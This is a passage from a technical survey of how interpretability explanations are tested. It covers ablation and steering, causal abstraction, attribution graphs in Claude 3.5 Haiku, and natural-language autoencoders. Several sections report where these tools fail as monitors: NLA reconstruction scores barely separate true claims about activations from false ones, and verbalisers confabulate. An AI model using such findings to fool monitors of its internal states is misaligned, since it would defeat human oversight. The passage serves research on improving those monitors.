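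According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), an ablation that has an effect suggests that the feature was necessary on the inputs tested, but another feature might compensate on different inputs. *Many Are My Names* (2026) uses steering instead of ablation because ablating one feature can leave others carrying the same information, but it acknowledges that steering takes the network outside its normal range.

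### States that the network never reaches

A network's response to a state that no input produces may reveal little about its normal behaviour. Inserting an activation from a real run can still create such a state. In the toy network, the input (1, 3, 1) gave activations of 3 and 1, and the interchange replaced the 3 with an 8 from another input. The first neuron can reach 8 and the second can reach 1, but no input with values between 0 and 4 produces both. For $2x_1 + x_3$ to equal 8, $x_1 + x_3$ must be at least 4, and since $x_2$ is at most 4, the second neuron's activation $\max(0, x_2 - x_1 - x_3)$ must be 0. The interchange correctly shows what the output rule does with 8 and 1, but that pair never occurs in the network's normal operation.

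Larger networks have many more activations that normally vary together, so changing one can much more easily create an impossible combination. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a case where this hid a real effect. The researchers had matched a learned direction to a known feature, but the direction pointed the opposite way. Steering along it pushed the output below zero. The network replaces negative values with zero, so the measured effect was exactly 0. If the researchers hadn't checked the sign, they would have concluded that the feature had no effect.

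Strong steering more often causes the opposite mistake. Paulo and colleagues point out that a strong enough intervention can make a model produce the same words whatever the prompt. This effect is easy to describe, so its description gets a good score. They recommend comparing only interventions that change the model's output probabilities by the same amount, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

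Trying several strengths helps show when this is happening. A gradual change in readable text is better evidence than a sudden one, especially if random directions of the same size have no similar effect. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered features that had been labelled "AI self-disclaimer" based on their strongest activations. The label refers to passages where a model mentions that it is an AI. Steering the feature in the Chinese model Qwen3 made the model switch to a contemplative style, while steering the one in Gemma 2 made that model begin to write as "we". A researcher who tried only one typical strength could have missed the switch, so a description of a unit's effect needs to state the range of strengths for which it holds.

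## Testing explanations that can be run

Unlike a written description, a runnable explanation needs no simulator, so everyone who runs it on the same input gets the same prediction. But someone still has to decide which parts of the explanation correspond to which parts of the network. The rule $6x_1 + 5x_3 \ge 4x_2$ matched all the toy network's outputs, but the reader made a wrong prediction about an ablation because they had paired the rule's left side with the first neuron.

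### Copying outputs and copying steps

In *Latent Debate*, Chen, Yin and Toni (2025) call a simple model a conventional surrogate if it imitates only a network's outputs, and a structured surrogate if it also imitates the network's internal states. If the network has internal states $h(x)$ and output $y(x)$ on input $x$, a structured surrogate produces $\hat{h}(x)$ and $\hat{y}(x)$, which should be close to $h(x)$ and $y(x)$.

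Their own surrogate treats the states in a language model's layers as arguments for or against a claim, and combines their strengths to predict whether the model will call the claim true. Its predictions matched up to 97% of LLaMA-13B's decisions. This is good evidence that $\hat{y}$ is close to $y$, but much weaker evidence that the model combines arguments this way.

Even a close copy of the outputs can leave out the most interesting part of what a network has learned. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained linear formulas to copy networks and measured the fit with a "linearity score",

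$$\lambda(f) = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x) - g(x))^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(f(x))},$$

where $f(x)$ is the network's prediction and $g(x)$ is the copy's. The score is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for one that does no better than always giving the network's average prediction. On a dataset of medical insurance costs, the copy scored 0.92. Eshbaugh then compared three models by how much of the variation in the real costs they explained:

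| Model | Variation explained ($R^2$) |
|---|---|
| The network | 0.87 |
| A linear formula trained on the real costs | 0.78 |
| The linear copy of the network | 0.67 |

The copy matched the network closely but predicted real costs worse than a linear formula built without the network. It must have reproduced some of the network's mistakes, because if the network had learned the average cost for every kind of customer exactly, its best linear copy would also be the best linear formula for the data.

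In a second experiment, Eshbaugh trained a network on Californian house prices, using only the middle 80% of the income range. The copy's linearity score was about 0.65 both in that range and in the richest tenth. The copy's typical error was 0.199 larger than the network's in the middle range but 0.086 smaller in the richest tenth. The score therefore did not show that the network had become the worse predictor.

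The copy in the insurance example still predicts the network's outputs well, but it can't explain why the network beats a linear formula. That advantage must come from the non-linear part of the network's behaviour, which the copy leaves out.

### The same swap in an algorithm and a network

An explanation that claims to match internal steps needs a test that interferes with those steps. Geiger, Lu and colleagues, in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, proposed one with three stages:

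1. Write the hypothesis as a causal model, which here means a small algorithm whose variables are each computed from earlier ones.
2. Choose an alignment, which assigns each variable to a part of the network.
3. Perform the same interchange on a variable and on its assigned part, and compare the two outputs.

If the outputs match for every possible interchange, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network under that alignment.

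Their example is a network that adds three numbers, $x$, $y$ and $z$. The hypothesis is that it first computes $S = x + y$, stores $S$ at a location $L$, and then adds $z$. The researcher picks a base input, (1, 2, 3), and a source input, (4, 5, 6). In the algorithm, $S$ is 3 for the base input and 9 for the source input. Adding the source input's $S$ to the base input's $z$ gives 9 + 3, so the predicted output is 12. The researcher then records the activations at $L$ while the network reads the source input, and inserts them at $L$ while it reads the base input. The network outputs 12, as predicted.

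This particular result is weaker evidence than it looks, because each number in the source input is exactly 3 larger than its counterpart in the base input. The network would output 12 whichever two numbers it adds first. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* uses the base input (1, 3, 5) with the same source, and this pair does separate the possibilities:

| What $L$ holds | Output for base (1, 2, 3) | Output for base (1, 3, 5) |
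|---|---|---|
| $x + y$ | 12 | 14 |
| $x + z$ | 12 | 13 |
| $y + z$ | 12 | 12 |
| Nothing that affects the output | 6 | 9 |

Geiger and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring a match for every pair of inputs. Single-digit numbers give 1,000 inputs and a million ordered pairs, which a computer can easily check for a small network. For language models, researchers have to sample pairs, so the result can depend on which pairs they choose.

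The interchange also reveals information that the network stores but doesn't use. Geiger and colleagues describe another adding network, with three hidden neurons that compute $x + y$, $x + y + z$ and $z$. The output copies the second neuron. A probe can read $x + y$ perfectly from the first neuron, but swapping that neuron's activation never changes the output. For the base (1, 2, 3) and source (4, 5, 6), the algorithm predicts 12, but the network still outputs 6. By our calculation, the algorithm's prediction would match the network's output for only 6.7% of the million pairs, those where $x + y$ is the same in both inputs.

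They also tried the method on real sentences. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread" contradict each other. A classifier based on BERT got 88.5% of new pairs right, and an older type of network got 46%. Interchanges showed that the BERT classifier partly followed a logical algorithm for the task, while the older network showed no sign of it.

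"Partly" calls for a graded score. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, define interchange-intervention accuracy as

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{\text{interchanges after which the algorithm and the network give the same output}}{\text{interchanges tried}}.$$

Interchange accuracy is one minus the risk if every query is an interchange and every wrong answer counts as 1. A network can get every ordinary input right and still score below 100%. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) gives an example with two true-or-false inputs and two intermediate variables. Each variable has 16 ordered pairs of inputs, which makes 32 interchanges. Six of them went wrong, so the accuracy was 26/32, or 81.25%.

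According to that paper, the higher the score, the more justified people are in reasoning about the algorithm instead of the network. This justification covers only interchanges, not other interventions such as steering a unit to a value that no input produces.

### Building a readable copy of a language model

To use causal abstraction, a researcher must propose an algorithm, and nobody has one for most of what a language model does. Researchers can use a replacement model to generate hypotheses. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built replacement models for two of Anthropic's language models: a small 18-layer model and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from 2024.

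Such models contain attention layers, which move information between tokens, and MLP layers, which process the information at each token with ordinary neurons. The researchers left attention alone and replaced the neurons with the features of a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If $\mathbf{a}^{k}$ is the list of feature activations in layer $k$, the reconstructed output of layer $\ell$ is

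$$\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W^{k \to \ell}\, \mathbf{a}^{k},$$

where the matrices $W^{k \to \ell}$ contain learned weights. Training pushes $\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell}$ towards the layer's real output and penalises feature activity, so that only about a hundred features are active at each token.

The best replacement for the 18-layer model, run without any correction, chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues used only harder prompts, which the original got right with a confidence below 80%. Even so, the replacement is too inaccurate to stand in for the original, and errors in early layers can grow as later layers build on them.

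They therefore make a corrected version for each prompt, called a local replacement model. It adds an error term for whatever the features missed and freezes the original's attention patterns. For example, if one entry of a layer's output is 3 and the features account for 2.6 of it, the error term is 0.4. All the activations and outputs then match the original's exactly on that prompt.

The error terms would produce an exact match however bad the features were, so the match isn't evidence for the explanation. The local replacement model and the original can differ once a feature is changed. If someone suppresses a feature and the features' share drops from 2.6 to 1.6, the local replacement model predicts 2.0, because its error term stays at 0.4. In the original, whatever produced that 0.4 may also change. Ameisen and colleagues use "mechanistic faithfulness" for how closely the two models'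 responses to such changes agree.

An attribution graph shows how the local replacement model reached its output. Its nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the error terms and the possible outputs. An arrow from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the strength

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the weight between them. For example, a feature with an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 1. The contributions add up to the total that determines whether $t$ becomes active. Error terms have outgoing arrows but no incoming ones, so the graph shows where unexplained amounts enter the computation but not where they come from.

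A full graph can have millions of arrows. Automatic pruning typically removes 90% of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained, but hundreds of nodes may remain. Researchers then group similar features by hand and label each group, so a published diagram is much simpler than the full graph and depends partly on their judgement.

Because attention is frozen, the graph shows what information moved from one token to another but not why the model moved it. When the 18-layer model completed the acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the word "National" had hardly any influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affected attention, so a reader could easily be wrong to conclude from the graph that the word didn't matter.

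### Checking the Dallas graph in the original model

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) treats attribution graphs as hypotheses and tests them on the original model. In the graph for a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote the answer "Austin". The model seemed to use a shortcut alongside these two steps.

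The researchers labelled and grouped the features before measuring any effects, then inhibited one group at a time in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Inhibiting the Dallas group weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features for saying a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" group left the Texas features largely unchanged but weakened the features for saying a capital. When the researchers inhibited those features directly, the model completed the sentence with words that weren't capitals.

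The swap from Texas to California works much like an interchange. The algorithm has one intermediate variable, the state. The base input is the question about Dallas, and the source input is the same question about Oakland. With the source's state put into the base run, the algorithm predicts "Sacramento", which is what the original model answered after the swap. This is strong evidence that something like the state mediates the answer.

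The researchers chose how strongly to intervene, so this swap isn't a pure interchange. Some other swaps needed a stronger intervention, particularly when the replacement wasn't a US state. To inhibit features, the researchers set them to a negative multiple of their normal activation. The transcoder's features never have negative activations, so these experiments may put the network into states it wouldn't normally reach.

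Šekrst and Geld examine how independent the Dallas test is of the replacement model. The features belong to the transcoder, so the experiment uses parts of the explanation to decide what to change. But the result comes from the original model, and a replacement that misdescribed the original would tend to predict effects that don't appear. Šekrst and Geld conclude that the test reduces the dependence on the replacement without removing it.

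An intervention's effects on other features are weaker evidence than its effects on the model's answers. To change a feature that writes to many layers, Lindsey and colleagues pick an intervention layer and hold the activations before it at their changed values. Up to that layer, the direct effects are certain to agree with the graph. Beyond it, a mechanism that the graph missed may overwhelm the predicted effect, or a path through several features may not exist in the original model at all. They therefore give most weight to the model's outputs, which don't have this problem.

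Across prompts, Ameisen and colleagues found the results of such experiments "generally qualitatively consistent" with the graphs, with some deviations. This is a fairly modest claim, since an effect can have the predicted direction but the wrong size. The published cases are also a favourable selection. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and found features for planned rhymes in about half of the poems. When they found these features, the graph's predictions could be very specific. In the poem about the rabbit, the graph located the planning at the line break. Changing the planned word's features there changed the ending, but the same change at other tokens had no effect.

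### Matching the activations themselves

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define explanatory faithfulness relative to a distribution of inputs, $D$. An explanation is faithful to the extent that, on inputs from $D$, the activations it gives for each layer closely match the model's own.

The definition rests on their view that a trained network already contains an explanation of its own behaviour, consisting of computations over the representations it has learned. They call this the ur-explanation and argue that it is unique. On this view, an interpretability researcher is trying to recover something that exists, and an explanation can fail to match it even if it predicts every output correctly. The simple rule for the toy network fails in this way. If we read its two sides as activations, it gives 11 and 12 for the input (1, 3, 1), whereas the two neurons' activations are 3 and 1.

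The definition doesn't say how to measure "closely", and it doesn't mention interventions. The second omission matters because a local replacement model would count as perfectly faithful if $D$ contained only its own prompt, where it matches every activation exactly. Yet Ameisen and colleagues stress that it may work by different mechanisms from the original. A wider $D$ helps because each prompt has its own error terms, which can't be reused on a new prompt.

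Causal abstraction has the opposite gap. It intervenes on internal steps, but the usual accuracy score compares only final outputs. Someone who plans to change a unit needs to know whether the explanation also predicts the other activations after the change, so we think mechanistic faithfulness is the most useful of these standards for that purpose, although it takes the most work to test.

### Searching for an alignment

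The adding example assumed that the researcher knew where to look for $S$. In a trained network, a variable's value may be spread over many neurons, and swapping whole neurons may then give misleading results.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues illustrate this with a network that outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. Two neurons store the inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, but along axes tilted by 20 degrees, so each neuron mixes both inputs. For example, if the base input is (0, 1) and the source input is (1, 1), replacing only $x_1$ should give (1, 1) and an output of 1. But swapping the first neuron's activation produces a state that corresponds to $x_1 = 0.88$ and $x_2 = 1.32$, and the network outputs 0. If the researcher rotates the axes back by 20 degrees, swaps the first coordinate and then undoes the rotation, the network outputs 1 as predicted.

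For larger networks, nobody knows the right rotation in advance. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) presents distributed alignment search, which trains the rotation so that the network's outputs after interchanges agree with the algorithm's predictions as often as possible. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) used alignments of this kind on the language model Alpaca.

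In the adding example, the location was fixed before the test, so the accuracy could only confirm or refute it. But a learned rotation is chosen by a search to make the accuracy as high as possible, so a high score partly measures how well the search worked. Two lines of criticism build on this problem.

### A swap that works by another route

Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is this the subspace you are looking for?*, showed that swapping the value along a direction can produce the predicted output through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. This can happen in a network with just three neurons, where for an input $x$ the first and third have the activation $x$ and the second is always 0. The output is the third neuron's activation plus twice the second's, and the first has no effect on it. In every ordinary run, the output is therefore $x$, and it comes from the third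 neuron.

Now suppose that a search proposes the direction that mixes the first two neurons equally. An interchange along this direction gives the two activations the same sum as in the source run, without changing the difference between them. For a base input of 1 and a source input of 3, the steps are:

| State | First neuron | Second neuron | Third neuron | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base run | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
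| Source run | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Base run after the interchange | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The output is 3, as it would be if the direction stored $x$. The same happens for every pair of inputs, so the interchange-intervention accuracy is 100%. But the interchange worked only because it activated the second neuron, which no input activates. The third neuron, which carries $x$ in ordinary runs, didn't change.

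Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) replied that this notion of an illusion is too broad, because it also covers intuitive explanations that Makelov and colleagues would accept. They attributed the illusions found in real models to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their alignments.

The disagreement over the word matters less if we ask what a user will infer. A user who only wants to control the output can use the mixed direction without ever being wrong, but one who concludes that the third neuron is unimportant will expect ablating it to leave the output intact, when the output actually drops to 0. Adding that ablation to the test reveals the mistake. Removing the first neuron from the direction also reveals it, since the output doesn't depend on that neuron. This leaves only the second neuron to swap, and swapping 0 for 0 has no effect.

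### Alignments that fit any algorithm

Rotations are a restricted kind of alignment, and nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires the restriction. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, examined what happens without it. They allowed any reversible transformation of a layer's activations, and proved that every algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of every network that solves it, for the kinds of interchange used in practice. The proof makes five assumptions:

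- The possible inputs form a list, even if it is infinite, as texts do.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, there is some set of activations that would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough room to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task, and so does the algorithm.

The intuition is that if every input produces unique activations in a layer, a sufficiently complicated transformation can identify the input from them and compute the value of any variable in any algorithm. After a swap, it can set the activations to whatever makes the rest of the network give the output that the algorithm predicts. Under these assumptions, the network that adds three numbers would perfectly match both an algorithm that starts with $x + y$ and one that starts with $y + z$.

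Such a transformation might exist without anyone being able to find it, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn some. They used models from Pythia, a family of open language models, and the task of identifying who receives something. One prompt introduces Juana and Kristi and ends with "Kristi gave it to", so the right answer is "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. Swapping in the opposite value should change the answer to "Kristi".

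With flexible transformations, the accuracy was 100% for models of every size with random weights, even though those models had learned nothing. The algorithm could also be aligned with the two smallest models after training, although they still couldn't do the task. The alignment must therefore have supplied much of the computation it was supposed to find.

Rotations gave more plausible results. In the largest model tested, which began to learn the task around training step 3,000, the rotations' accuracy tracked the model's own performance and approached 100% only at the end of training, whereas the flexible eight-layer transformation was nearly perfect throughout. But even the rotations sometimes scored higher than the model on the task, so they may also have learned part of it themselves.

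The same thing happened in a small network trained on a puzzle about two pairs of objects, where the answer depends on whether both pairs are equal or both unequal. Accuracy fell sharply in the third layer with rotations, but the drop disappeared with flexible transformations, so it may not show where the network uses the information. Flexible transformations reached over 80% accuracy even on a version of this network with random weights.

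In Frigg and Nguyen's terms, an alignment is the key that translates between the algorithm and the network. If the key can be as complicated as the network, it can contain the whole answer, and the algorithm doesn't have to describe anything in the network.

There is good evidence that networks store some information in non-linear ways, which a rotation can't isolate, so Sutter and colleagues don't conclude that researchers should always use rotations. Their dilemma is that a strict alignment may miss information the network stores, while a flexible one may find information that isn't there. Researchers can justify a rotation if they have reason to think the network stores a particular variable linearly. Otherwise, Sutter and colleagues recommend weighing accuracy against the complexity of the alignment, although nobody has a principled rule for how much complexity is too much. Researchers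 had the same argument about probes years earlier and never settled it.

Testing on new material is a more practical restriction. The flexible alignments worked on new sentences with familiar names but failed on sentences with names that hadn't appeared in training. An alignment that had found how the network represents the giver shouldn't depend on the names. The proof doesn't rule out this failure, because it shows only that a perfect alignment exists, not that it can be learned from limited data.

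Researchers who train their own network can also use interchange intervention training, which Stanford AI Lab describes. They fix the alignment first, then train the network to give the algorithm's answer after each interchange as well as on ordinary inputs. Because the alignment can't be adjusted to fit the network afterwards, high accuracy on new interchanges is much stronger evidence about the network. However, the method produces a new network with the desired structure and doesn't explain one that already exists.

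## Testing text generated from activations

Researchers can test a neuron's description on new inputs, but text generated from an activation vector describes only that vector, which may never occur again. They therefore need another source of correct answers, and what a good score means depends heavily on which source they choose.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about an activation vector, such as "What language is this text in?" Researchers give it the vector together with the question. To train it, they need questions with known answers. In the dataset that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used, an instruction in the conversation determines the answer. For example, a user tells the assistant to construct a paradox about quantum mechanics, and the oracle learns to answer questions about what the assistant is doing. Some oracles first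 learn a simpler task, which is to reproduce up to 50 of the tokens that came before a given activation.

An oracle is easy to score when the right answer is known, because it answers the question directly and nobody has to interpret a description first. But the question also gives the oracle material for a guess, so an oracle asked whether a network represents the user as a Russian speaker can give a plausible answer without getting it from the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewordings of a question shifted their oracles' scores by about 10%. When they asked one oracle about a model's answer on bypassing electronic locks, it produced an unrelated, made-up story about a memorable brand name.

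Even a correct answer may not come from the activation. Li and colleagues, cited in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026), found that existing benchmarks for such tools can be solved from the conversation transcript alone, and that the tools' output often reflects their own knowledge rather than the network's. A better test is whether a tool can recover a secret that researchers have trained into the network and that never appears in the conversation. Karvonen and colleagues found that the activation oracles they introduced could recover such secrets.

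### How a natural-language autoencoder works

A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) needs no questions and no labelled answers. It works in four steps:

1. Researchers run the target network on a text, take the activation vector $h$ at one layer and token, and scale it to length 1.
2. The verbaliser, a copy of the target network, reads a fixed prompt in which the activation vector takes the place of one token. It then writes four or five short passages, $z$.
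3. The reconstructor, another copy of the network that stops at the layer $h$ came from, reads $z$ without seeing $h$. A learned formula turns its last activation into a rebuilt vector, $\hat{h}$.
4. Training adjusts the reconstructor to bring $\hat{h}$ closer to $h$, and rewards the verbaliser for writing text from which the reconstructor does well.

The error is the squared distance between the two vectors. Since both have length 1,

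$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 = 2 - 2\cos(h, \hat{h}),$$

so reducing the error is the same as increasing the cosine similarity, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Researchers usually report the fraction of variance explained,

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2},$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. Suppose that the average cosine similarity is 0.9, which makes the error 0.2, and that guessing $\bar{h}$ every time gives an error of 0.8. The FVE is then 0.75. The NLAs for Anthropic's Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

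The verbaliser writes nonsense at first if it starts as a plain copy of the network, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues began by training both parts on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of the text before each activation. They had asked Claude to focus on what a language model must be "thinking about" at that point. This training gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. During later training, a penalty kept the verbaliser's writing close to the style of the summaries. The NLA therefore describes a network's thoughts at least partly because Claude's summaries did.

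The researchers claim that the texts became more informative during training, on tests where they knew the right answer. Some gains were small, such as the improvement from 83% to 86% by the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on one classification test. The researchers don't claim that a good reconstruction makes a text faithful. They point out that nothing in the objective requires the text to be readable or related in meaning to the activation, and that the verbaliser might infer things that the activation doesn't contain. Anthropic was less careful in its public announcement, where it counted an explanation as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction.

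### What a good reconstruction shows

Šekrst and Geld argue that a text can contain enough information to rebuild an activation while being wrong about what the activation does. They imagine a text claiming that an activation occurs on apologetic words such as "sorry" and that it is the model's decision to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough for the reconstructor to rebuild the activation. If so, deleting the second claim would leave the score unchanged. Replacing it with a false one, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only to the extent that the new words changed the rebuilt vector.

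A false claim can still produce the right vector, because the reconstructor learns mostly from the verbaliser's own texts. If the verbaliser wrote "estimating the reader's social class" whenever the network was softening bad news, the reconstructor could learn to turn that phrase into the right vector, and the score would be excellent. Starting from sensible summaries makes such a mix-up less likely, but the objective doesn't rule it out.

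An experiment by Michael Zhang and Alex Turner, described by Denamganaï, comes close to this case. They trained one NLA from ordinary summaries and another from implausible ones. The two had almost the same reconstruction score (FVE), 0.70 and 0.68, but a language model judged 7.6% of the first NLA's claims plausible and only 0.7% of the second's. Both percentages are low, and nobody had validated the judge, but the reconstruction scores barely differed despite a tenfold difference in judged plausibility.

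A text can also score well without explaining anything. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained a reconstructor that read only the last 12 tokens of the original text. It reached an FVE of 0.64, while an NLA that received the activations at 12 consecutive tokens reached about 0.8. That NLA copied 11 consecutive tokens from the source on average, compared with about three for an ordinary NLA.

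Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested how much individual claims contribute by deleting them one at a time. Deleting a true claim about the source text increased the error more than deleting a false one, although the trend was noisy. Deleting a false claim on a related subject increased the error more than deleting a false claim on an unrelated subject. According to Šekrst and Geld, this pattern is expected if the reconstructor rewards closeness to the subject, because true claims are usually the closest. None of the deleted claims was about what the network was doing, so the experiment did not test the claim about softening bad news.

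### Identifying an activation and denoting it

Identifying an activation is different from denoting it (the comparison is ours). Any text can denote an activation if a researcher decides that it does, just as the salt shaker stood for Madagascar. The researcher needs no information about the activation to do this, and the text can't be wrong as a name.

A text identifies an activation if a reader who doesn't know which activation it came from can use it to find the right one. Success depends on how much information the text contains about the activation and on what the alternatives are. A summary of a conversation about trademarks is enough to distinguish its activation from those of a conversation about cooking, but perhaps not from the activation one token later. Success also depends on the reader, because a reconstructor might understand a code that people can't.

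An NLA's text may be false even if a reader can use it to identify the right activation. Šekrst and Geld compare this to a witness who describes a suspect well enough for the police to pick them out of a line-up, but who may be wrong about what the suspect did that night. Similarly, the reader may draw false conclusions from the text about the network's reasons.

### True accounts against false ones

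Denamganaï measured the gap between identifying an activation and distinguishing a true account of it from a false one. The experiment used 40 real conversations and a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The NLA's own reconstructor stood in for a human monitor. It rebuilt a vector from each competing text, and the text whose vector had the higher cosine similarity with the real activation counted as the monitor's choice. This should favour the NLA, because the reconstructor trained alongside the verbaliser and the comparison uses the real activation, which a human monitor couldn't read.

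In the identification test, each original text competed against eight texts from other conversations. It won all 320 comparisons.

For the other test, a separate language model rewrote the original to include one, two or four false claims, keeping at least 96% of the words. In one case, it changed "trademark" to "copyright" in a text with nine claims. The original won between 56% and 64% of these comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. With one false claim, it won 60.2%, with a standard error of 6.7 points over 35 conversations, so the result is compatible with guessing.

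The angles between the vectors explain why. Before any edits to the text, the rebuilt vector was about 22 degrees away from the real activation. Adding one false claim increased the angle by an average of 0.06 degrees, while substituting another conversation's text increased it by about 24 degrees. By our calculation, cosine similarity drops from 0.93 to 0.70 with the wrong conversation but falls by only about 0.0004 with the false claim. A light paraphrase that kept every claim increased the angle by 1.78 degrees, so the reconstructor was more sensitive to new wording than to a false claim.

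The reconstructor may still respond slightly to a change of meaning. Denamganaï had predicted that fluent false claims would be harder to reject than mechanical word swaps, but the swaps were harder, with the original beating them only 48% to 51% of the time.

These results assume that the verbaliser's original text is true, which looks doubtful to us. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked texts from a released NLA for the same model and found that the source failed to support, or contradicted, 92.6% of the claims they could check. If Denamganaï's originals were similar, many of the edits replaced one false claim with another, and even a perfect judge of truth would have had no reason to prefer the original. The experiment still shows that the reconstruction score barely responds to individual claims,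 but the 60% figure isn't a clean measure of how well the score separates true claims from false ones.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, measured the response to individual claims without this assumption. If $\tilde{r}(z)$ is the reconstruction score of a text, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and $z_{\neg c}$ is the same text with claim $c$ changed, then

$$\Delta\tilde{r}(c) = \tilde{r}(z) - \tilde{r}(z_{\neg c})$$

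is how much the reconstruction depends on the claim. The texts of a released Qwen NLA scored 0.84, but changing a claim lowered the score by more than 0.05 for only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims. The true proportion is probably higher, because the method isn't very sensitive. In a control with a topic that Dingeto knew the activation contained, it detected the topic only 28% of the time.

The reconstructor's dependence on a statement doesn't show that the statement is true either. Dingeto also trained small NLAs on texts made from templates, where every fact was known. In all five standard runs, the reconstructor came to rely on false wording as a private code, which a separately trained reconstructor mostly ignored. Full-size NLAs show little sign of such codes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that translating the texts into French barely reduced the FVE, and in Denamganaï's experiment,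 a rewrite by another model usually did little damage.

### Confabulation as reconstruction improves

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their NLAs confabulated, or invented fluent but false details, at a substantial rate that stayed roughly flat during training. Claims were more reliable when they described the general theme of a text rather than specific details, and when they recurred at several tokens.

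Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models and found that things got worse. They used a language model to split each generated text into claims and compare every claim with the source. This comparison excluded predictions of later text and claims about the network's hidden computation. Another judge saw only the NLA's text and answered questions about the source. For the released NLAs, 76% to 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted by the source, yet this judge picked the source's correct continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time.

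A text can get details wrong and still be useful. In one example, the source gave Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, while the NLA's text gave his "actual full name" as Kristopher Ellis and then as Tracy Ellzell. Both names are wrong, but a reader would still learn that the sentence was about someone's real name.

During training, the correlation between the FVE and a "confabulation index" was 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus. The index's name is a little misleading, because it gives equal weight to false or unsupported claims and to writing defects such as repetition. The share of unsupported claims also rose, but much less than the correlations might suggest. Both the FVE and the index tend to rise during training, so their correlation doesn't prove that better reconstruction causes confabulation. These results differ from the flat rate in the Claude NLAs, possibly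 because the models or judges were different.

Lek and colleagues propose a remedy, Flow-NLA, based on a weakness in the reconstruction objective. If $\mu(z)$ is the average of the activations that are compatible with a text $z$, the lowest expected error a reconstructor can achieve is

$$2 - 2\|\mu(z)\|.$$

Suppose an activation has two entries and is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). The text "horizontal" rules out the last two. But the first two still average to zero, so the lowest expected error is 2 with or without the text, and the verbaliser gets no reward for writing it.

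Flow-NLA gives the reconstructor the text and a noisy copy of the activation, and the reconstructor has to remove the noise. Lek and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which the real activation is (1, 0), the noise has a standard deviation of 0.6, and the noisy copy is (0.55, 0.5). By our calculation, the noisy copy alone makes (1, 0) 51% likely and (0, 1) 44% likely. Adding the text "horizontal" rules out (0, 1) and raises the probability of (1, 0) to 96%. Because the text helps the reconstructor, the verbaliser earns a reward. In training, this reward combines many levels of noise.

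| Target model | Unsupported or contradicted claims, standard NLA | The same, Flow-NLA | Questions about the source answered correctly, standard NLA | The same, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus 8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

Flow-NLA makes fewer false claims without losing much useful information, but most of its claims are still unsupported. The theory explains why the new reward favours more informative texts, but not why those texts should be truer. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that the reward can still favour unsupported wording.

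### Training the network so that claims can be checked

Dingeto changes the target network instead of the NLA. The method, RECAP, adds simple linear classifiers during the network's training, which predict chosen facts from its activations. The network then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{facts}},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$ is its usual error in predicting text, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{facts}}$ is the classifiers' error, and $w$ sets how much the classifiers count. This pushes the network to store the chosen facts in a form that is easy to read. Afterwards, an auditor can train a fresh probe on the activations and use it to check the NLA's claims about those facts.

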